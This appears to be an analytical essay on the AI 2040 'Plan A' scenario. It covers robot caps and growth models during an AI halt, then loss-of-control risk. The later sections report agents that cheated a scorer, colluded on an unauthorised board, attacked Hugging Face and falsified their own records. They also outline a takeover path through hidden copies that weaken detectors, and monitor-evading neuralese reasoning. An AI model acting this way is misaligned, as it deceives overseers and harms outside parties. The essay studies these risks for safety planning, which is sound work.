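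Land for the factories is a minor problem. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or ten square kilometres. Minerals aren't a hard limit either, according to Binder, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output and even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

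Electricity is a tighter constraint in the early years, because power stations are already a large industry and cost a lot to build. In Binder's model of the build-up, generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Most of the new demand would come from chips. Plan A allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, along with chips that have the computing power of five billion Nvidia H100s. If each robot drew half a kilowatt, they would use about 40 gigawatts in total, or 8 percent of average American electricity consumption. Five billion H100s would draw 3,500 gigawatts, about seven times the country's consumption. Even if the chips were ten times as efficient as H100s, they would use almost nine times as much power as the robots.

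Permitting and construction times differ widely between countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Western companies can save time by converting old plants, as Ford did in Louisville in eight to ten months. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast episode with Binder, gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Western building times unless many projects overlap. Tables of what industries buy from one another are also a poor measure of how long companies wait for permits.

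Binder's stronger argument is that regulation would move the factories elsewhere. If one American state kept robots out, a neighbouring state would take them and the profits, and the same would happen between countries. A limit on robots is therefore a matter for international agreement, and Plan A treats it as one.

### Plan A's cap on robots

In Plan A, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors from all sides can monitor the factories much as they monitor data centres. The main reason, according to Alexander in *Introducing Plan A*, is that if American output grew 150 percent a year and Chinese output 100 percent, American output would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the United States could crush China. Monitoring would also make it harder to turn new medical technology into weapons, and the zones would keep enormous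 factories away from people's homes.

The countries also cap the growth of robot and chip production at fourfold a year, and companies trade permits that cost around $200,000 per robot in 2032. Kokotajlo's figure of one doubling a year is for the resulting economic growth. The cap allows two doublings a year, so the number of AI copies could also grow fourfold.

Fourfold annual growth, or doubling every six months, is a very loose limit. It is twice as fast as Forethought and Binder expect automated industry to copy itself with present technology. Companies in the scenario are still desperate for more permits, which is possible while robots are a small part of industry, because ordinary factories can switch to making them. Later on, the limit would constrain companies only if robots had become much better at building robots than Binder assumes. If the American limit kept rising fourfold a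 year from 80 million in 2032, it would reach about five billion in 2035, or 15 robots per person.

The 80 million figure is also hard to reach with humanoids. If the world were making 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and output then grew fourfold annually, it would have roughly 60 to 115 million by the end of 2032. The United States would need most or all of them. Plan A also keeps AI below expert level until 2035, so less capable systems would have to run this build-up. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a favourable post on the forum LessWrong, expresses disappointment that the scenario doesn't explain its robot forecasts in more detail.

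With a broader definition of a robot, 80 million is easy to reach. The world made 49 million drones and wheeled robots in 2025, so at that rate a cap that counted vacuum cleaners would fill up in less than two years. Negotiators would have to decide whether a self-driving lorry is a robot, and whether a machine with eight arms counts once or eight times. At $200,000 a permit, companies would have good reason to build fewer and larger machines. A limit on the number of powered joints would be harder to evade, but also harder for inspectors to check.

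The permit price looks low, too. A robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would earn about $263,000 a year. That would cover the $200,000 permit and the robot's own $30,000 cost in under 11 months, so companies should bid well above $200,000 for a permit that lasted as long as the robot. The price makes more sense if permits expire after a year, or if the spread of robots has already made labour much cheaper.

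Dividing the total between countries may be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. If each country's share depended on how many robots it already had, China would keep its lead, and the United States would object. A limit per person might narrow that lead but would still allow China about four times as many robots as the United States. Any compromise would also have to survive American elections. Democrats would likely want a low cap to protect jobs, and Republicans a high one to create wealth.

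It's unclear whether the cap should start in 2032. One of its purposes is to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip plants if the deal collapses and its rival destroys them. Few robots will be capable of that in 2029, so the cap could wait a year or two while governments settle the rules on compute. But if robots and AI would otherwise cause mass unemployment by about 2031, a cap in 2032 would come too late to reduce the initial job losses. American voters might demand limits at home before then, while the Chinese government would face much less pressure to match them. The United States would then enter the talks having already restrained its own industry.

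## How fast the economy could grow during a halt

A country with enough robots and expert-level AI could grow quickly even if the machines never improved, because they could build more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, calls machines self-replicating when they can do all the work of production, including making more of themselves. It distinguishes this from self-improvement, in which machines do the research that makes the next ones better.

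A halt at human-expert level would bar AI from doing the research that makes AI more capable. AI could still design better batteries, motors and chip plants, and robots and factories could keep multiplying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that self-replication would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automated research might not. If so, a halt would not restrict the more dependable source of growth.

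### Output when machines replace workers

Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to more capital, and economists usually put it at about one-third.

In an economy with one unit of labour and A set to 1, eight units of capital produce two units of output a year. If people invest half of that output and 5 percent of the existing capital wears out, they add one unit of capital and lose 0.4, so capital grows by 7.5 percent. With 27 units of capital, output is only three units, investment barely exceeds wear, and capital grows by 0.6 percent. Growth stops at about 32 units, because the same workers get less use from each extra machine. Rich countries have kept growing by improving technology,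 which has raised what a worker can produce by about 2 percent a year.

If machines can do every job, labour stops being scarce. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the formulas become

Y = A × K

growth rate = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. A is now output per unit of capital, or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, how many machines a machine can build per year. Growth no longer slows as capital piles up. With d at 5 percent, the growth rates are:

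| Output per unit of capital (A) | 20 percent of output saved | 50 percent saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2% a year | 12% a year |
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 35% | 95% |

Present equipment would give an A of roughly one-third. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). It produced about $29 trillion in 2024. If replacing each worker with a robot and the chips to run it cost $100,000, total capital would come to $86.5 trillion, and each dollar of it would produce 34 cents a year. An economy that saved half its output would double in a little over six years at that ratio, and in about one year if A were 2.

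### Getting more from each machine

For A to rise from one-third to 2, each dollar of capital has to produce six times as much. Expert-level AI could provide part of that increase without getting any smarter. An office or factory that people use for 50 hours a week could run all 168 if machines did the work. Owners could also direct new investment to things that make other things, whereas much of today's capital is houses and roads.

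Binder calculated a yearly doubling from American industry tables, assuming owners reinvest everything. This corresponds to an A of about 1.05. If they reinvest half, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 21 months, close to the 20 in his detailed model. An A of 1 therefore looks possible with existing production methods. Such estimates can change when their inputs are revised. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of growth with free labour, gave moderately lower rates after a May revision made its figures for robots and computing more realistic.

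Raising A from 1 to 2 probably takes better machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied the American economy since 1950 and found that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. People's productivity hardly grew. At 3 percent a year, A would take 23 years to double. To double within a five-year halt, it would have to grow 15 percent a year.

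Copies of a fixed system might manage that through sheer numbers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world now. If the stock of chips kept growing at its recent pace, research effort could increase tenfold in under three years.

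Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find. Economists' usual estimate implies that doubling the level of technology takes about eight times as many researchers, plus time for their work to pay off. Trammell and Korinek cite another estimate that accounts for researchers' average ability falling as more people enter the profession. Companies could avoid that problem by running copies of their best system, and doubling the level of technology would then take about three times the effort. Some research also needs information that comes only from building and selling things, which extra researchers alone can't provide. Doubling the level of technology within five years seems possible on these numbers, though I would not base a forecast on that.

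If technology (A) keeps improving, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Land and minerals would eventually limit this acceleration, but they account for less than 5 percent of income. When the model includes them, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by their share of income, so technology that improved by 1 percent a year could support growth of 20 percent a year.

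### The case for more than 30 percent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year. One of their models suits a halt well, because it keeps technology and chip prices fixed and lets only the numbers of AI workers and machines increase. In that model growth passes 30 percent if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips and electricity needed to do an average worker's job would cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software matches the brain's efficiency. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. If each AI worker also needs a $30,000 robot to do physical work, the required saving rate rises to 43 percent, which is near China's level and about twice America's.

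Erdil and Besiroglu also reviewed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and a preference for things made by people, and considered none of them decisive. They still put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about 50%.

Epoch AI built a more detailed model, called GATE, in which AI investment, automation and growth reinforce one another. Using this model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, which was less automation than they had expected. Growth passed 30 percent when AI could do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They then tried to slow growth by assuming that AI developers underinvest because others capture much of the benefit, that investors doubt how far automation will go, and that displaced workers never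 move to other tasks. Under all three assumptions, growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

GATE's forecasts for particular years are much less convincing. With its standard settings, the model predicted 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and put the ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Investors spent far less. They may have been too timid, or the model may exaggerate the returns from automation, and Potlogea and Ho can't say which.

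A halt would also remove one driver of growth in the model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of AI workers available for each task. A halt would freeze the share, but the number of workers could keep growing. The 20 percent figure comes from a simulation in which the share is still rising, so governments that froze AI at 30 percent of tasks shouldn't expect growth to stay at 20 percent. Freezing AI at human-expert level would reduce growth much less, provided robots could do the physical jobs.

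The AI Futures Project forecasts far more growth than that for Plan A. According to a footnote in *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with governments limiting AI and robots. (The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", which a reader pointed out can't be right.) A 200-fold increase over the decade averages 70 percent growth a year, but growth in 2032 is about 50 percent, so output would have to nearly double every year from 2033 onwards. World output per person would rise from around $14,000 a year now to close to $3 million at the end of the 2030s.

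For output to double every year while people save half of it, A has to be about 2. With Binder's A of 1, the world would have to reinvest everything to grow that fast, leaving nothing for the dividend Plan A pays to citizens. The forecast therefore depends on machines being about twice as productive by the early 2030s as Binder's tables imply, while AI in the scenario is still below top-expert level.

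### Tasks that only people can do

All these growth rates assume that machines can replace people at nearly everything that matters. Jones and Tonetti think a few stubborn tasks could hold back the rest, and they call such tasks weak links. Their basic formula is

Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Each numbered Y is the amount of one task that gets done. The elasticity σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another.

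With σ at 0.5 and only two tasks, the formula reduces to Y = 1 / (1/Y1 + 1/Y2). Suppose a hospital needs diagnosis and nursing and has 10 units of each, so its output is 5. If AI multiplies diagnosis by 100, output rises to 9.9. Even unlimited diagnosis would raise it only to 10, because the nurses can't look after more patients.

The next table applies the same idea to a whole economy. People start out doing every task, then machines take over some share of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts. The table shows the factor by which output could grow when σ is 0.2, the value Jones and Tonetti use, and when it is 0.61, the value implied by GATE's standard settings.

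| Tasks automated | σ = 0.2, workers stay put | σ = 0.2, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers stay put | σ = 0.61, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 | 35 | 345 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 316 | 1,190 | 119,000 |

At 90 percent automation and the lower σ, output grows 18-fold if displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks, but only almost doubles if they cannot. Even if workers move freely, Plan A's 200-fold growth would require machines to do about 88 percent of tasks with GATE's σ and nearly 99 percent with Jones and Tonetti's.

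Jones and Tonetti also modelled something close to a historical halt. They asked how the American economy would have developed if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving. They found that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that more capital and labour can't explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Improving existing machines helps less and less if no new tasks are automated. Better tractors, for example, would add less and less to the economy if farming were the only work ever mechanised.

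This is good evidence against expecting much from a halt at a low level of AI. It is weaker evidence about a halt at human-expert level, when few tasks would be left for people. Businesses could also keep automating after AI capability stopped advancing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper than workers, which can happen because wages rise or robots get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that if robots can be built at all, rising wages eventually make them worth buying, even if they are too expensive at first.

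Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the long-run pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Critics still quote a January 2026 draft, in which output was just 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been. Jones and Tonetti replaced those simulations in March, and they describe the newer numbers as preliminary too. They still rely on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year, a measurement they call heroic.

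*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 as his fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then and attributes almost all of the disagreement to robots. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, while Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. Jones's examples of tasks that will stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class, sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring an old building. Of these, only the rewiring would delay the construction of robot factories.

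Pascual Restrepo, an economist on Anthropic's advisory council, has put this distinction into a growth model. In the model, some work is a bottleneck for growth and the rest is supplementary. As compute expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows with compute. People may keep some of the supplementary work. A halt wouldn't prevent any of this if expert-level AI and robots could do the bottleneck work.

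Another blog post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), lists things missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. Companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, and the supply of digital workers could grow much faster than the human population. Both could happen during a halt. The post also lists AI improving itself, but a halt would rule that out.

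### If AI stopped at its 2027 level

If governments froze AI before it reached human-expert level, say at its 2027 level, would growth still pass 5 percent a year? Suppose those systems could eventually take over 30 percent of the tasks people now do, and workers moved to the other 70 percent. By the formula behind the last table, output could rise by at most 56 percent with Jones and Tonetti's σ, or 147 percent with GATE's.

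The yearly growth rate then depends on how long businesses take to put existing AI to use. If they need ten years, the gain adds 4.6 or 9.5 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of about 2 percent, so total growth passes 5 percent in both cases. If they need 20 years, the gain adds 2.3 or 4.6 points a year, and only the higher figure brings growth above 5 percent. If displaced workers found no other useful work, the total gain with Jones and Tonetti's σ would shrink to 9 percent.

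These are all upper limits, because they assume that machines can do their share of the work in unlimited amounts. The 30 percent figure is also a guess. Any such boost is temporary, because growth falls back once businesses finish adopting the frozen systems. Kokotajlo compared AI frozen at its mid-2026 level to the internet over 20 years, and the internet never pushed American growth above 5 percent for long.

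AI below human-expert level is a better tool, so growth speeds up while the economy adopts it and then returns to its earlier rate. AI at human-expert level could also let machines build their own replacements. If the robots are good enough, there is no obvious reason for the faster growth to stop once adoption is complete.

### Buyers and delays

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that this can lead to explosive growth in textbook models. They still regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. At 4.7 percent, incomes double in 15 years, which they already consider massive. At 16.6 percent, incomes would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent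 in every year through 2033, and would lose if Plan A's growth rate for 2032 applied to the United States.

They think double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- businesses automate quickly and across the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on what machines make
- somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain
- automated research makes technology improve explosively

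A halt would give businesses more time to adopt AI and would keep the most capable hacking systems from being built, but it would weaken automated research, the last of these conditions. I doubt that automated research is strictly necessary, since in the machine-only formula an economy with an A of 1 and a saving rate of 20 percent grows by 15 percent a year with no new technology. If A were one-third, Moll and Imas would be right to require it.

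A more serious problem for the optimists is that a product's effect on growth depends on its share of spending. Suppose factories double their output of some product every year. If people spend half their income on it, the doubling adds about 50 percentage points to growth. If the product gets so cheap that it takes up 5 percent of spending, the doubling adds only about five points. People might then spend most of their money on things machines can't multiply, such as a house on a particular street or an hour with a human therapist.

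Robots that companies buy to build more robots count towards output, so an industrial boom can raise measured growth even if households gain little from it. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines make machines without human help, but producing consumer goods and services still requires people. If consumption rises with capital at the usual exponent of one-third, it grows by 25 percent a year when the stock of machines grows by 95 percent, and by less than 4 percent when the stock grows by 12 percent. A country's robot factories could therefore double every few years while its citizens experienced something close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

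Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects to much of Plan A, including its central planning, the power it gives to governments and its economics. He rejects 50 percent growth in 2032, and thinks the scenario moves far too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and integrated into organisations. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it had argued for fast growth at length and that Krier hadn't engaged with the argument. In the comments, one of the project's members guessed that Krier doesn't believe AI will ever fully automate the making of robots and chips. Another commenter thought that people in such disputes usually agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about its effects.

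Krier objects partly to the timing of the growth figures, and a halt lasting decades would give slow organisations time to catch up. If regulators and insurers take 15 years to approve robots, Plan A's growth figures for the 2030s are wrong, but the economy could still reach the same growth rates in the 2040s under an indefinite halt.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Published forecasts differ by almost as much as the formulas allow. They range from 0.1 to 30 percent for AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of these forecasts, including two from 2023 that are more typical of economists. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton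 Korinek expected 2.8.

Low numbers like these might only mean that economists don't expect AI to become very capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates the question of how capable AI will become from how fast the economy would then grow. It describes a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI performs at the level of highly competent chief executives, and robots can do every task in autonomous factories and work in any home faster and more reliably than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average of being the closest match to reality. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year up to 2050, against 2.5 percent without any assumption about AI. That would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

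The rapid scenario is close to human-expert-level AI with good robots, so 3.5 percent is the closest survey estimate of growth during a halt. That seems low if robots can staff every factory, unless factories remain a small part of the economy or owners build few new ones.

At the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled the economy from 2026 to 2030 under three paths of AI progress. In their model, AI takes over a growing share of mental work and displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Growth also stays in single digits in the middle case. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. That is close to GATE's 12 percent growth when AI does 40 percent of tasks. But again, this is the growth rate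 in a year when AI is still taking over new work, and a halt would slow that process.

The economists' 3.5 percent looks less strange in the machine-only formula. With an A of one-third and a saving rate of 20 percent, an economy in which machines do every job grows by 2 percent a year, no faster than the United States does now. To grow by 3.5 percent, it needs an A of about 0.43. Replacing all the workers removes the limit on growth, but to grow fast the economy still has to put a lot of its output into new machines, and those machines have to be productive.

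Owners would have strong reasons to invest more. With A at one-third, a dollar of machinery would earn 28 cents a year after depreciation, several times what shares have usually returned. But people who expect to be ten times richer in a decade have less reason to save today, and a government that paid out the proceeds as a dividend would encourage them to spend. Trammell and Korinek don't think theory can settle which effect is stronger. During a halt, the amount invested would be partly a political choice, since whoever sets the number of robot permits also sets how much anyone can usefully invest.

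## Loss of control and misuse: what a halt delays and what it leaves

The AI copies and robots behind this growth would do most of the world's work, so they could do enormous harm if they acted against human intentions. People propose a halt mainly to prevent that. A halt works best against dangers that arise because an AI is smarter than the people checking it. It does much less to prevent harm from very large numbers of AIs at human-expert level, or from people who misuse them.

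### Dangers that come from outsmarting people

If a superintelligence proposed a new way to train its successor, human engineers who didn't understand the method couldn't check it, and might have to rely on the AI's assurance that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects a race to produce this situation quickly. In his July interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined people overseeing a type of AI that another AI had invented the week before, based on an earlier type that nobody understood either.

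At human-expert level, a human expert could in principle tell good work from bad at every task the AIs do, but there would be far too few experts to check it all. A billion copies running at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 100 billion people, or about 12 for every person alive. Humans could check only a sample, which would reveal common faults but miss rare ones, and would have to leave the rest to other AIs. Suppose the copies complete 100 billion tasks a day and sabotage one in ten million, or 10,000 a day. Inspectors who checked 10,000 random tasks a day would need almost three years, on average, to find a single sabotaged task.

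Hidden misalignment is harder still to detect. An AI with the wrong goals may realise that its developers would retrain it if they knew, and behave well until they can no longer stop it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that developers can't test for this both safely and directly, because to learn whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take control, they would have to give it one. A halt postpones the point at which a dishonest AI could get past its safeguards, but it doesn't make the AI honest.

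A halt could also help developers keep AI reasoning readable. Current systems work through long problems by writing notes in ordinary language, which monitors can read. A system might work better if it passed its internal representations directly to its later reasoning steps, a method researchers call neuralese. Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese could be five times as efficient, which a company racing its competitors would find hard to turn down. A company would be tempted during a halt too, because even if it couldn't sell smarter AI, it could run five times as many copies. A limit on capability alone wouldn't prevent that, so an agreement would need a separate rule requiring readable reasoning.

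In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research build better ones, perhaps going from expert level to far beyond it in less than a year. A flaw in one generation's goals could pass to the next before anyone noticed. A halt prevents such an explosion for as long as it holds, and its value depends on how likely the explosion would otherwise be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation on his podcast between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the economists behind the 30 percent growth model. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent, and they agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

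### The Hugging Face incident

AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to escape their control. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

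OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat and noticed signs of other agents. About 1,200 ended up on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

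Hundreds of agents worked on shared projects, and one of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board ran low on computing budget and passed its work to a successor that had more. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents acting as recruiters. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but more than 90 percent of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began soon took part.

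The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the known cases were small tests. But the investigators were relying on those same records, so they may have missed other cases.

The team spent six days at OpenAI, and its account ends on 13 July. The team did not study how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI confirmed METR's figure for the number of attackers and called the incident a warning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

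### The same behaviour in a billion copies

If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, about 2.4 percent used the message board. The same share of a billion copies would be 24 million. The 24 million figure is only an illustration, because the incident depended on faulty tasks and a shared computer system, both of which engineers can fix. The agents' projects also sometimes broke down in conflict.

A bigger concern is that so many agents made the same choice. Because copies share their training, an argument that persuades one may persuade nearly all of them. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of turning against its owner in a given year. If the copies fail independently, a billion of them produce about ten million incidents a year, and guards can deal with each agent separately. If they all fail together, 99 years in 100 have no incidents on average, and in the other year the guards face a billion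 hostile agents at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second looks safer until the copies fail.

Plan A would have AIs from different companies check one another, which would help only if the watchers didn't side with the agents they watched. The July agents were generally inclined to help their peers. All of them came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from the incident whether a rival company's AI would have reported them or joined in.

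Longer assignments could lead to larger failures. The July agents were pursuing a score on a test. Kokotajlo expects companies to train later systems to maximise annual profits or win a war, and thinks agents with such goals would misbehave on a correspondingly larger scale. A halt wouldn't stop companies from assigning such work to expert-level AI.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the attack went more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the path she describes, agents set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They recruit more capable models as the company trains them, and gradually gain control as the company hands over more of its work. Once governments and armies depend on the same AI systems, the group can seize power. A halt would deprive such a group of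 smarter recruits, but the company and governments would still give AIs more work every year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, this may well happen before AI reaches expert level in every field, and a halt at that level would come too late to prevent it.

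A commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is less alarmed, comparing such tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. The commentator finds that in ordinary use the same models avoid situations that would tempt them to misbehave. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that the agents wanted power. It offers less reassurance about a billion copies, because the test's developers included impossible tasks by accident and a whole economy would contain many more such tasks. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs are mostly nice.

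### Deliberate misuse

A criminal who got past a company's safeguards could use its model for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Kokotajlo expects defenders to win most such contests because they will have more money and better AI. A halt would shrink their lead in AI, since attackers could catch up once the best models stopped improving. Plan A would make catching up easier because it calls for all AI research to be public and for dozens of companies to be at the same level. The AI Futures Project wants this mainly to keep anyone from gaining a monopoly.

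A halt would also help defenders against cyberattacks. If AI systems stopped getting better at hacking, software companies could run the best ones on their own code until the systems found no more flaws, and attackers with the same systems would have little left to exploit. Securing old equipment that nobody updates would take years, but a halt might last that long.

Biological weapons are Kokotajlo's main exception, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen could cause a disaster that even much better-equipped defenders couldn't stop. 80,000 Hours introduces an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange by describing AI that designs genomes from scratch and outperforms virologists at lab work. A halt would prevent AI from inventing pathogens beyond the reach of any human scientist. But part of the danger is that human-expert-level AI would give many more people help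 as good as a top virologist's, and a halt at that level wouldn't prevent this.

The risk also grows with time. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 percent a year, it would be about 5 percent over a five-year halt and 18 percent over 20 years. Continuing to superintelligence wouldn't automatically lower that risk. Either way, governments would need better biological defences and tight control over who can use AI for virology. Strict separate limits on a few AI skills like this would probably cost the economy little.

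### How Plan A would use the time

Plan A begins with safeguards, on the assumption that the AIs are still misaligned. Several AIs from different companies monitor each AI at work. Other AIs practise evading the monitors, and engineers fix the weaknesses this exposes.

Besides relying on these defences, researchers try to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. They change the training, observe how behaviour changes, and use interpretability, a set of methods for working out what is happening inside an AI system. Companies also look for and remove training tasks that can't be solved as intended, because an agent can earn a reward on them only by cheating. In a race this isn't their top priority, and according to Kokotajlo, they probably still train agents on some coding tasks of this kind. The July incident shows what can happen when capable agents are given impossible tasks.

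Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of well-funded work could produce AIs with a strong aversion to lying, though nobody could guarantee how they would behave in untested situations. Huge numbers of these AIs would then look for more reliable methods. They might design systems that people can understand from the start, or prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, and each trusted generation of AIs would help build the next.

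Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but finds it plausible that a billion honest expert-level AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. Three years of such work would equal 300 billion years of work by one researcher, though much of it might go unused. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft notes by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for an AI company with a lead of at most a year. They expect human understanding to limit progress, because people would have to understand the research well enough to know it was right before letting the AIs go further.

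Suppose alignment would take human researchers 50 years, including five years of judging results. AIs working 100 times as fast could do the other 45 years of work in under six months, but people would still need five years to judge the results, however many copies of the AIs were running. This supports Kokotajlo's view that alignment would take years rather than months, even with a nearly unlimited workforce.

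### Whether the researchers can be trusted

People could save those five years by letting the AIs judge their own research, but they would first have to know that the AIs were trustworthy, which is much of what the research is supposed to establish. Kokotajlo's answer to this problem is that the first AI researchers only need to be honest enough at tasks that human experts can still evaluate, not perfectly aligned. People can test that honesty before giving them harder work.

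The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expects the plan to fail at this point. As Kokotajlo explains its view, decision-makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned, before any honest AI workforce existed. A halt would then leave a billion copies with the same undetected flaw doing alignment research.

The METR investigation shows the problem on a small scale. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had run in the test, and it missed some of the falsified records. The work used about $400,000 of AI services, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, studying one transcript from each of a billion copies would cost $300 billion.

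Untrusted AIs could still do useful work when people can check the results. They could find flaws in monitoring systems, which engineers can confirm, and write many mathematical proofs, which software can check. It is much harder to check whether a proof's assumptions fit the real world, or which of several research directions deserves ten years of effort. A dishonest AI could do the most damage in these judgements, which are also the ones people would most like to delegate.

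In their notes, Greenblatt and Larsen describe an alternative to handing judgement to AI, which is to copy human brains into computers so that minds derived from people could work at AI speed. They guess, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AIs and possibly trillions of dollars. A company with a few months' lead would have almost no chance of doing it, but a long halt might leave enough time.

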